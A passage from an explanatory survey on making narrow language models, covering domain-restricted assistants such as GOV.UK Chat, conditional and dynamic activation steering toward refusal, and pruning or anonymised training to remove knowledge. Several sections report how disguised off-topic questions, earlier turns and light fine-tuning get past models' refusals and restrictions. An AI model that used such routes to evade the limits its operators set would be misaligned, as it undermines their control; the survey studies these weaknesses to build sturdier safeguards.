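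This method was tested on dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security. It lowered Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy, measured after retraining, by over 30 times as much as the best earlier method did, with a thirtieth of the general damage. The directions it protects should include much of what the model needs for grammar. But the study covered 347 questions, while LAW targeted 40,182 facts in GPT-J. The study also measured general damage by the loss on Wikipedia text, which has the same weakness as perplexity.

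## A health assistant made by conditional steering

Unlearning is meant to change what a model's weights contain. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients may need only a model that answers health questions and declines all others, which is much easier to make. Its weights can still contain unrelated facts, such as the capital of France, as long as the model declines questions about them.

### How engineers ordinarily build narrow assistants

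Engineers usually start with a general model and give it a system prompt, instructions placed before every conversation. The prompt describes the assistant's job, lists what it may and may not discuss, and gives a stock reply for all other requests.

Developers can also add a classifier, a separate program that screens out off-topic requests. A tax question may be on-topic for one assistant but not another, so *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) trains its classifier on pairs of system prompts and user requests, all generated by a language model.

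With retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in approved documents and puts them in the prompt, so the model can answer questions as if in an open-book exam. Fine-tuning trains the model further on text from the domain, which changes its weights. This can teach a model more medicine, but it isn't designed to remove what the model knows about law.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, combines all of these except fine-tuning. It became available in the government's phone app on 14 May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of an earlier test version, lists the model as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no further training. The system instructs the model to ignore its training data and use only government guidance.

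A program first rejects questions that contain personal data, such as a card number. Claude then sorts the question by type, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer. A search program looks through about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 web pages, and Claude writes an answer from the best matches. Safety checks run before and after Claude writes the answer (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

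More than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat roughly 26,000 questions in two pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 90% of answers were accurate, up from 76% in the earliest tests, and that the system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only questions that the system answered, about 79% of questions within scope got an accurate answer. Many of the answers counted as inaccurate were correct but incomplete. The system also blocked all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate response.

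### How often instructions fail

None of these figures shows how often an assistant answers harmless off-topic questions. To measure this, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, made 21 assistants, including some for patients, from general models using only system prompts. They asked each assistant questions within its field and 3,351 off-topic exam questions. They then disguised the off-topic questions as requests within the assistant's field. The table shows English results for some of the models.

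| Model | Answers questions in its field | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

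The best models of 2025 could therefore follow such instructions well, while small open models often ignored them. More detailed instructions helped. Qwen-3 30B refused 29.8% of plain off-topic questions with only the first paragraph of the system prompt and 82.3% with all eight paragraphs.

Adding a reminder after the user's question, telling the model to return to its system prompt, sometimes helped even more. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, while the model still answered 98.3% of the questions in its field. But it cut the share of questions in its field that Gemma-3 27B answered from 73.7% to 37.1%.

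Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples of questions to answer or refuse. Qwen-3 4B then refused only 2.9% of plain off-topic questions, down from 59.6%. Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate on these questions fell from 94.2% to 53.6%, although it refused more of the disguised ones than before. Training a model to refuse can therefore backfire, but this was one small training run, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't work.

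### How conditional steering works

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposed another way to restrict a model. Ordinary steering with a refusal vector makes a model refuse almost everything. Conditional steering adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition, such as not being about health.

The method needs two vectors, a refusal vector v and a condition vector c. To find v, the researchers followed each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and 100 of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"). They recorded the model's hidden states on these openings, subtracted the overall average, and took the direction along which the states varied most. They found c the same way, but compared prompts about health with prompts about other things and averaged the states over the whole prompt.

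The rule for changing a hidden state h is

h′ = h + f(s) · αv

where α sets the strength and s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c:

s = cos(h, proj_c h), with proj_c h = ((h·c)/(c·c)) c

This simplifies to |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), the size of the cosine between h and c, ignoring its sign. The function f is a switch:

f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

A search program tries many layers and thresholds θ and keeps the pair that best separates the training prompts. It also chooses whether to test for similarity above or below θ, because at some layers a low similarity indicates the topic. The method checks h at an earlier layer than the one where it changes h.

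As written, the rule makes the model refuse prompts on the chosen topic. To make an assistant for that topic, the engineer flips the comparison, so that f is 1 for every prompt that fails the original test.

### One health prompt and one about a film

In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters built on Llama 3, the search put the health check at layer 4 with a threshold of 0.014. A prompt counts as being about health if the similarity between its state and the health direction exceeds that threshold. This corresponds to an angle of about 89.2 degrees, so even a health prompt's state may be nearly perpendicular to the health direction, and the method relies on small but consistent differences.

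Suppose hidden states have only three numbers and c = (1, 0, 0). One of the study's health prompts is "Create a suggestion for treating common cold symptoms effectively." If its hidden state at layer 4 is (0.02, 1, 0), then s is about 0.02. This is above the threshold, so the flipped rule sets f to 0. The hidden states don't change, and the model suggests rest and fluids.

The matching ordinary prompt asks for a hashtag for the film Wonder Woman 1984. If its state is (0.008, 1, 0), then s is about 0.008 and f is 1. The program now adds 1.7v at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24, with a different v for each layer. If v at layer 15 is (0, 0, 1) and the state there is (0.3, 1, 0.2), the new state is (0.3, 1, 1.9). This is a large move toward refusal, and the model's reply is likely to begin with an apology.

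The program checks the condition only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the program adds the refusal vector for every token of the reply. If it doesn't, the program never adds the vector, even if an answer about colds drifts into film trivia.

The researchers first tested the switch on harmful requests. Hermes 2 Pro normally refused 19.3% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones. Adding the refusal vector every time raised these rates to 98.0% and 91.8%. When the vector was added only if the condition was met, the model refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and only 2.4% of harmless ones.

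### Restricting a model to one domain

For the domain experiment, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 ordinary instructions to fit five categories: health consultation, legal opinion, hate speech, sexual content and crime planning. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being" for health and "Write three aspects of copyright law" for law. From each category and from the original instructions, they used 700 prompts for training and 500 for testing. To find each condition vector, they compared that category's 700 training prompts with the 3,500 from the other categories and the original set.

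As a test, the researchers then reversed the comparison, so that the model should answer only prompts in the chosen category, such as hate speech. The model refused more prompts from the other categories, including four not used in training: gambling, financial advice, violations of privacy and malware. This is an important advantage over training a model on a list of forbidden topics, because an engineer can't list every topic other than health.

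The restriction worked better for categories whose prompts differed more in meaning from the rest. For example, restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse other prompts more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. One vector may therefore not be precise enough for a legal assistant, and a health assistant may have similar trouble with neighbouring topics such as diet, insurance and sport.

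Steering also beat prompting in most categories, but the prompt only told the model to answer one category and refuse the others. Results from Lei and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt would have done better, and that the best models of 2025 might not have needed steering. Steering still looks attractive for small open models, which often fail to follow even detailed instructions. It requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies don't usually provide for closed models.

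Each set of matching prompts had a similar structure and length, so the condition vector couldn't rely on form alone. But the test prompts came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, and real patients write much messier questions. The study also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "harm", "illegal" and "consequences", so a normal answer about the consequences of breaking a contract would have counted. Measuring the increase over the unsteered model removes some of this error, but not necessarily all of it.

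Steering and prompting can also work together. Lei and colleagues prompted a model to act as a medical scheduling assistant, then steered its hidden states toward obeying the assistant's rules. They steered it on every request, without a condition. With Qwen-3 4B, refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 78.1% to 87.5% and of disguised ones from 4.8% to 17.5%, and the assistant answered no fewer legitimate questions. With Ministral 8B, refusals of disguised questions rose from zero to 39.1%, but the share of legitimate questions it answered fell from 77.1% to 64.7%.

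### Steering by degree and by dimension

A switch treats a prompt just past the threshold like one far beyond it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which first appeared in December 2025, replaced the switch with a number between 0 and 1. Combined with ordinary steering, their method (DSAS) gives

h′ = h + g(h) · αv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

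The vector w and the number b come from a simple classifier, which the researchers trained at each layer on 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 neutral ones. If w·h + b is 2, g is 0.88 and the steering is nearly at full strength, while if it is −2, g is 0.12. The program computes g for every token, so the steering can rise and fall within a single reply.

The researchers tested the method on toxic language. The table compares settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowered MMLU exam scores by at most 3%.

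| Method | Gemma-2 2B: toxicity | Gemma-2 2B: perplexity | Qwen 2.5 7B: toxicity | Qwen 2.5 7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 14.81 | 29.4% | 10.66 |
| Steering every token equally | 4.5% | 15.52 | 14.2% | 11.12 |
| The on-off switch of Lee and colleagues | 14.1% | 14.83 | 11.1% | 11.12 |
| DSAS | 3.5% | 14.78 | 9.8% | 11.02 |

On Wikipedia sentences, Gemma's perplexity with DSAS was almost the same as without steering, and Qwen's rose by 3.4%. But these sentences are rarely toxic, so the results mainly show that the steering stays weak on unrelated text. They give little evidence about the quality of the text that the method does change.

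An example in which the researchers steered a model away from bananas shows both. Given the start of a story about an old man in a forest, the model with ordinary steering began writing about computer code, while the model with DSAS continued the story. But given a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, one version with DSAS avoided bananas by writing the nonsensical claim that the monkey "lives in the file".

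*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, September 2026) also selects which numbers in a hidden state to change. It changes a number only if that number reliably differs between wanted and unwanted text and its current value is more typical of unwanted text. For example, if a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with the same spread in both, the method changes it only when it exceeds 1.

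They compared methods within similar limits on perplexity and exam performance. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, and perplexity was 16.06. DSAS reduced the toxic share to 3.52%, with a perplexity of 15.76. Both methods combined reduced it to 0.48%, with a perplexity of 16.54, 3% higher than without steering. In Qwen-3 1.7B, the combination reduced the toxic share from 6.42% to 2.32% and raised perplexity by 4.8%.

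Making a model avoid a subject within a tight perplexity budget is evidently harder than making it polite. When Fereidouni and colleagues steered Gemma away from seven concepts, such as football and churches, references to those concepts fell on average only to 53% of their original level, compared with 68% for DSAS alone.

Neither study tested an assistant restricted to one domain. Wikipedia perplexity would also be the wrong measure for a health assistant, because most of Wikipedia is off topic and the refusal vector is supposed to disrupt the model's normal response to off-topic text. A better test would measure the fluency of answers to health questions, including those near the boundary of the topic.

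### Requests that straddle the boundary

Suppose a patient asks a question about both health and law, such as "Does my employer have to pay me while I'm off work with depression?" The original method computes one score for the whole prompt, so the model either answers freely or is steered toward refusal at full strength. If the score is close to the threshold, a small change in wording could change the outcome.

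An engineer can lower the threshold to let more mixed questions through, but this also lets through more off-topic ones. Lee and colleagues showed that engineers can combine conditions. A rule that refuses prompts unless they are about health or law would allow the question about sick pay, and a rule that refuses anything about law would block it. Neither rule would make the model discuss the depression and decline the legal part. Steering each token separately might do that, but nobody seems to have tried it, and a refusal vector at half strength might produce a muddled answer instead.

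Some requests are about health but still not allowed. CareCompanion, one of the assistants that Lei and colleagues built, helps patients prepare for appointments and manage their medicines, but must not diagnose or prescribe. If a patient describes a rash and asks whether it is shingles, the request would pass any test for health topics. The engineer would need another condition to detect requests for a diagnosis, and such requests may look very similar to permitted questions about symptoms.

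*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a user asks an assistant for clinical research software which treatment to choose, although the assistant is meant only to explain how to configure the system. Answering could break regulations even if the advice is correct, so the paper recommends that such assistants refuse or redirect the request.

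GOV.UK Chat handles unclear cases more flexibly, asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and giving a partial answer when the guidance covers only some of it. The Government Digital Service introduced clarifying questions after noticing that some pilot users got no answer because of how they had phrased their requests. A health assistant could give a partial answer to the question about sick pay by explaining how depression can affect work and directing the patient elsewhere for the law.

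Earlier messages can also make an assistant less likely to refuse off-topic questions. A human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised question. Conditional steering may have a similar weakness if the program checks the whole conversation, because ten messages about diabetes could make a later question about football look more like a health question.

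### Narrow behaviour, general knowledge

Conditional steering changes no weights, so the assistant still has all the general model's facts. When a prompt passes the health test, f is 0 and h′ equals h, so the assistant computes exactly what the general model would. Its health answers are therefore as fluent as the general model's.

A model that had really lost all knowledge outside medicine would give worse medical advice, because many health answers depend on that knowledge. For example, a patient flying from London to Sydney may ask whether to pack insulin in a suitcase and when to inject it. A good answer depends on how cold an aircraft's hold can get, how long the flight takes and the time difference between the two cities.

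Users can also still get the off-topic facts by phrasing a question as a medical one, for example by asking which city's hospitals would hold the records of someone who had a stroke near the Eiffel Tower. A low score on a closed-book geography test would therefore be evidence that the model refuses such questions, not that it has lost the facts.

GOV.UK Chat also keeps its general knowledge. Claude can't ignore its training data, because it learned English from that data. The instruction can only make Claude more likely to rely on the passages it receives. If those passages are incomplete, Claude may still fill in the rest from memory, so the Government Digital Service also evaluates whether answers strictly follow the retrieved guidance.

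## Cutting a general model down to one domain

A steered health assistant is as large as the general model it came from. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether an engineer can instead make a small model that is good at one thing and contains little else. They studied two obstacles. A network may be able to learn some skills only after simpler ones, so training it on the domain alone can fail. A trained network may also spread each skill over many components, so pruning (deleting components) can remove wanted skills along with unwanted ones.

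### Skills that build on simpler skills

The researchers demonstrated the first obstacle with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has four control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit points to its own group of four task bits. When only one control bit is on, the network must give the parity of its group. When all four are on, it must give the parity of all 16 bits.

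The 16-bit problem is very hard to learn directly. Changing any single bit reverses the answer, so knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict it. But a network that can already find the parity of each group only has to combine four results.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small problems and the large one, and 27 of them learned the large problem within two billion examples, most within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the large problem alone learned it. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two also benefited from the mixture, but they learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. This suggests that the deeper networks find the small parities in one layer and combine them in the next, although the shallow networks must have benefited in some other way.

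Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Medical writing is a more worrying case, because a model probably has to learn ordinary English before it can learn much from a description of a disease. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a model from random weights using only examples from the domain they wanted to keep. It never acquired basic language and scored nearly 0%. But their medical collection had only about 52,000 examples, so the model may have had too little text.

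### Skills spread over many neurons

If training on the domain alone fails, the engineer has to start with a general model and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity problems, A and B. They wanted to keep a network's ability to solve the hardest problem in A and remove its ability to solve the hardest problem in B.

They gave each neuron an ablation score, the size of the change in the loss on A when they switched that neuron off. They then deleted neurons in order, starting with the lowest score. For language models, they estimated this score from gradients, much as Hanna and colleagues did for connections:

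ŝ = |g₁θ₁ + g₂θ₂ + … + gₙθₙ|

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the neuron's weights, and each g is the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding weight.

Pruning quickly damaged skill A, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. That is too little training to learn the problem from scratch, so the network must have kept part of its original solution. However, skill B often came back too, at least partly, even when the researchers had pruned as much as they could while still being able to recover A. How entangled the two skills were depended on the network's size and its random starting weights. In some networks, the same pruning removed B permanently.

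To separate the skills, the researchers trained the network further on A with a penalty called group lasso:

loss on A + λ · (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + …)

Each w is the list of one neuron's weights, ‖w‖ is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons share a job and each has weights of length 1, the penalty is 2λ. If one neuron does the whole job with weights of length 1.41 and the other's weights fall to zero, the penalty is only 1.41λ, although the sum of the squared weights is still 2. The penalty therefore pushes training towards using few neurons, and it shrinks any neuron that isn't needed for A. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning.

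### Handwritten digits and Python code

The next experiment used images of handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised 98.7% of digits. The narrow task was to recognise only even digits. Michaud and colleagues compared two kinds of pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible answer, instead of learning just the correct answers.

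Every method had to reach 97% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, both kinds of pruning did so with fewer training examples than the alternatives. Pruning could also produce smaller networks, since the other methods did not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Pruning heavily at the start, letting accuracy collapse, and then retraining often worked best.

For language models, the narrow task was to predict Python files. The researchers started with Llama-3.2 1B, deleted 50% to 95% of its MLP neurons and 50% to 90% of the numbers in its hidden states, and trained the rest on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, these models predicted Python substantially better than models trained from scratch or distilled from Llama-3.1 8B. This is useful to someone who already has a general model, but the comparison leaves out the large amount of text Llama was already trained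 on. Group lasso, which worked well on the parity problems, was less efficient here than simply pruning and retraining.

Choosing what to delete hardly mattered. In one test, the researchers deleted half the neurons and 20% of the hidden-state dimensions. By the time a model pruned by score had regained the original loss of about 1.3 nats per token, a model pruned at random had reached 1.301. The researchers therefore found no sign of a set of "Python neurons" that an engineer could keep while deleting the rest. Part of the explanation may be that the score poorly estimated the effects of deleting hidden-state dimensions. The logarithms of the estimated and true effects had a correlation of only 0.05 for those dimensions, compared with 0.80 for neurons.

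This experiment provides little evidence about removing facts because Michaud and colleagues did not test the image or language models outside their narrow tasks, a limitation they acknowledge. It is unclear whether a pruned language model could still name the capital of France or write an English sentence.

### Models that come in removable pieces

A mixture-of-experts model, such as the OLMoE model in the aphasia experiments, may be easier to cut down because its MLPs are already divided into separate experts. A small router selects which experts to use for each token. If an engineer deletes an expert, the router selects from those that remain, while attention and any always-active experts are unchanged.

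Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned two very large models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which have 256 experts per layer. For each domain, they ran the model on 25 questions together with its own answers, and scored every expert by adding up the following over all tokens:

g · ‖e‖ · (1 − cos(h, h′))

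The router gives the expert's output e a weight g, so g · ‖e‖ is the most this expert can add to the hidden state. An expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10 counts for more than one with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 2. The last factor compares the hidden state before and after the experts act, so tokens the experts hardly change count for little.

With only the best 128 experts kept in each layer and no retraining, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.6% on eight tests, compared with 67.2% for the full model. The average was 17.4% with 128 randomly chosen experts and 45.2% with the best 64. These averages come from models pruned separately for each domain. The next table shows how three of the 128-expert models performed outside their own domains.

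| Test | Full model | Pruned for maths | Pruned for coding | Pruned for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1% | 79.2% | 38.0% | 64.6% |
| Coding | 63.3% | 46.1% | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9% | 46.9% | 39.9% | 70.1% |
| Medical licensing exam | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 75.9% |
| Finance exam | 82.1% | 58.2% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Operating a computer | 40.5% | 3.5% | 16.0% | 4.2% |

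The losses outside the chosen domain are large but far from total. The coding version still scored well above chance on the medical exam. Lost facts also don't explain all of the drop in scores. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 random experts scored 0% on the same exam, which is below chance, so it was evidently failing to produce usable answers.

Dong and colleagues also tried a more precise deletion, removing only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain and not for the other two. Removing the science-only experts lowered the model's science score from 70.9% to 59.1%, while its maths score rose slightly. This selectivity is desirable, but the model kept most of its science knowledge.

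### Where the language is

To get language without facts, an engineer would want to delete the experts that hold knowledge and keep those that every text needs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report such a division in *The Illusion of Specialization*. In three models, the most heavily used experts were largely the same across nine subject areas, with an average overlap of about 0.87. Based on examples, the researchers conclude that this "standing committee" handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handle the knowledge of each field.

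This seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that the 16 leading experts were mostly different for maths, coding and science. The difference may be partly due to method, because Wang and colleagues generally recorded the router's choices at the last token of a multiple-choice question, where the model is about to name an option whatever the subject.

Two deletion experiments give firmer evidence that some experts are needed for everything. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three of the thousands of experts in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and made the output repetitive. Deleting three other experts from a late layer raised perplexity only to 8.71.

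Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, deliberately made a related mistake. Jha ranked the experts in Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, by how much more they contributed to code than to general text, and kept the top half. The smaller model fell into loops and solved 20% of a set of Python problems, down from 89%. Jha had removed the experts that contribute heavily to every kind of text, including those that handle syntax and formatting. Ranking experts only by their contribution to code kept the score at about 90%.

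The opposite approach, keeping the general experts and deleting the specialised ones, is closer to what this question requires. Dong and colleagues came close to this when they used ordinary web pages to choose which of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep. The pruned model scored 0% on maths and coding and 29% on science, where guessing gives 25%. They didn't check whether it could still write good English. By contrast, *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that when general text guided the pruning of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, about half the experts could be removed before scores fell below the original, with a similar pattern in every subject. In those models, pruning by general text seems to have removed spare capacity rather than knowledge.

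Experts may be too large a unit to remove. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models. The top 6.25% of neurons for two text samples overlapped by 58% to 74% when the samples came from the same domain, compared with 15% to 24% when they came from different domains. But each domain's neurons lay in experts that also served other domains. Deleting a whole expert therefore removes both wanted and unwanted neurons, the same problem Michaud and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

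### Fluency after the cut

Moderate pruning can leave fluent writing intact without retraining. The best evidence comes from translation, which requires fluent language but much less stored knowledge than answering questions. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, deleted half the experts in GPT-OSS 20B, and its average translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 (out of 1). The model translated between English and five languages, three of which the researchers had not used to choose which experts to delete.

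Heavier pruning did require retraining. With seven-eighths of the experts removed, the model failed on every input. After training on 10,000 translations by the original model, it scored 0.871, with 4.2 billion parameters instead of 20.9 billion. Before retraining, heavily pruned models mostly failed by looping or producing malformed output, but the translations they completed could still be good. The models had apparently kept much of their ability to translate but could no longer use it reliably.

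Perplexity would have been a poor guide to this kind of failure. When Jha deleted a random half of Qwen3.6's experts, the model's perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but it solved only 31% of the Python problems. A perplexity test always gives the model correct text to continue. When the model writes by itself, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and one bad token can start a loop.

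Fluent output can also hide a loss of accuracy. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pruned four models for biomedical use. Two Qwen models with many experts per layer still summarised medical papers about as faithfully as before with half their experts removed. But in Nemotron 3, the share of summaries with unsupported claims rose from 20.1% to 44.7% on one test, while automatic measures of similarity to a reference summary barely changed. Even with only a quarter of its experts removed, a Qwen model copied "ng/ml" as "mg/ml", making a concentration a million times too high. The correct unit was in the text it was summarising, so the model made the error by misreading its source rather than by lacking knowledge. Such errors are a serious problem in a model meant to rely on documents.

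### What happens to the other facts

Deleting an expert destroys its weights, so a fact stored only there is gone. But the coding version of DeepSeek-R1 still has a good deal of medical knowledge in the experts used for code, and there may be more than a low score indicates.

A small amount of training can greatly improve a heavily pruned model. Removing three quarters of Qwen3.6's experts raised its perplexity on general chat from 5.2 to 30.9. Jha then trained less than 1% of the pruned model's weights on 1,863 answers written by the original model, leaving the remaining experts unchanged. This took less than three hours on one small machine and lowered perplexity to 9.4. Training on 1,863 answers can't have taught the model much about the world, so most of the improvement must have come from making better use of what remained. Some of what it recovered may have been factual knowledge, but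 better formatting and grammar would also lower perplexity.

Sasaki and colleagues tested recovery more directly, using a method that narrows a model through training, without deleting anything. They trained the model normally on the domain to be kept. At the same time, they had it write varied text and trained it to give every possible next token the same probability on that text. This training disrupts grammar as well as facts, so outside the domain the model tends to produce gibberish, which the system replaces with a fixed refusal.

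After the researchers narrowed OLMo-2 7B to medicine, its average on medical exams fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%, and GPT-5 rated the clarity of its medical answers 4.82 out of 5, down from 4.99. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, about the level of guessing. This looks like removal on the closed-book test alone, but one of the narrowed models went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering about 40% of them after training on just 400 ordinary instructions. The researchers conclude that the narrowing had suppressed these abilities without fully erasing them.

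None of these studies retrained a pruned model on some facts to see whether others came back, a test that most unlearning methods have failed. The small translation model would be a good candidate, because it writes fluently in several languages with an eighth of its original experts, and nobody has checked whether it still contains general facts, such as the capital of France.

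## Models that never learn the facts

Every method of removing knowledge after training leaves some doubt about whether the knowledge is gone. For example, a heavily pruned translation model may still store the capital of France. A model that never learned the facts would avoid this doubt, and building one would also show whether a model can become fluent without them.

### Grammar and facts as models grow

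If facts take up most of a large model, a small model should have most of the grammar and few of the facts. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez tested this in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) on 23 models from seven families, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured linguistic competence with the grammar benchmark BLiMP, along with a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and three tests of whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. For stored facts, they used TriviaQA without its supporting documents and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

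They then fitted a straight line to each average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, against the natural logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.029 for language and 0.059 for stored facts, so a model ten times as large typically scores about 0.07 higher on language and 0.14 higher on facts. Size explained 81% of the variation in fact scores, but only about half of the variation in language scores.

The difference is larger for grammar alone, as two of the families show.

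| Model | Grammar (BLiMP) | Facts (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 79.1% | 5.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 80.5% | 18.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 80.2% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 82.2% | 37.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 81.8% | 62.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 81.2% | 73.6% |

OLMo 2's score for facts nearly doubles between 1 and 32 billion parameters, while its grammar doesn't improve. The language average rises with size mainly because of the inference and paraphrase tests, where the smallest model scored 41% and the best 81%. The models had no solved examples on these tests, so some of that rise may come from handling the question format better.

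However, BLiMP leaves less room for improvement than TriviaQA, because a model that starts at 79% is already close to the human score of 89%. Collado-Montañez and colleagues also conclude that language ability levels off beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters while factual knowledge keeps growing, but their significance tests don't support this contrast. The gain from medium-sized to large models was not significant for either language (p = 0.062) or stored facts (p = 0.078). The safer conclusion is that very small models already have most of the grammar that BLiMP tests.

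In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models on simple machine-written stories that used only words a small child would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories several paragraphs long.

A small model still learns some facts, probably the most common ones, such as the capital of France, because small models tend to use their neurons for whatever is frequent. It is also worse at reading comprehension. On tests that supply a text, SmolLM2 averaged 0.58 with 135 million parameters and 0.72 with 1.7 billion. Getting good comprehension without the facts therefore requires a larger model and some way to keep it from learning them.

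### Replacing names with placeholders

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) removes names from the training text. One program finds the names of people, places, organisations, nationalities, products, events, laws, languages and titled works, and another replaces each name with a placeholder made of its type and an arbitrary label. "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles" becomes "PERSON442 was born in GPE861", where GPE stands for a country, city or state. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow who did what. The labels mean something different in the next document, so the model can't build up facts about PERSON442.

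*LMEnt* (2025) points to growing evidence that models build their knowledge around the names of things, which is a reason to expect this approach to work. When someone uses the finished model, a program replaces the names in the question and any accompanying passage, runs the model, and restores the original names in the answer.

The researchers trained pairs of models from random weights, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text, with everything else the same. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on 2.5, 10 or 20 billion tokens. This is very little text compared with the 11 trillion tokens used to train the released SmolLM2 1.7B, so the researchers also trained every model on examples from each test before scoring it. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

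| Test | Ordinary model | Anonymised training |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (completing facts), closed-book | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia), closed-book | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMA with context | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD with context | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| HaluBench (spotting unsupported answers) | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday common sense) | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 75.0% | 80.7% |

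This is close to removing knowledge while keeping fluent language, since recall is almost gone and reading is intact or better. The context raised the ordinary model's LAMA score by only 5 points, compared with 42 points for the other model, so many of the ordinary model's answers may have come from memory.

The anonymised model also handled poor evidence better. When the researchers added irrelevant or misleading sentences to a passage, its score fell from 92.0 to 82.6, while the ordinary model's fell from 91.2 to 78.5. In another test, a version trained on 10 billion tokens could search Wikipedia before answering. It gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model.

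It is less clear that the missing facts caused the better reading, because placeholders also make some questions easier. To say who played Jack in *Titanic*, the anonymised model only has to copy one token already labelled as a person, while the ordinary model has to write out a name. The name-recognition program also adds knowledge from other text, which it uses to tell whether a name such as "Jordan" refers to a person or a country.

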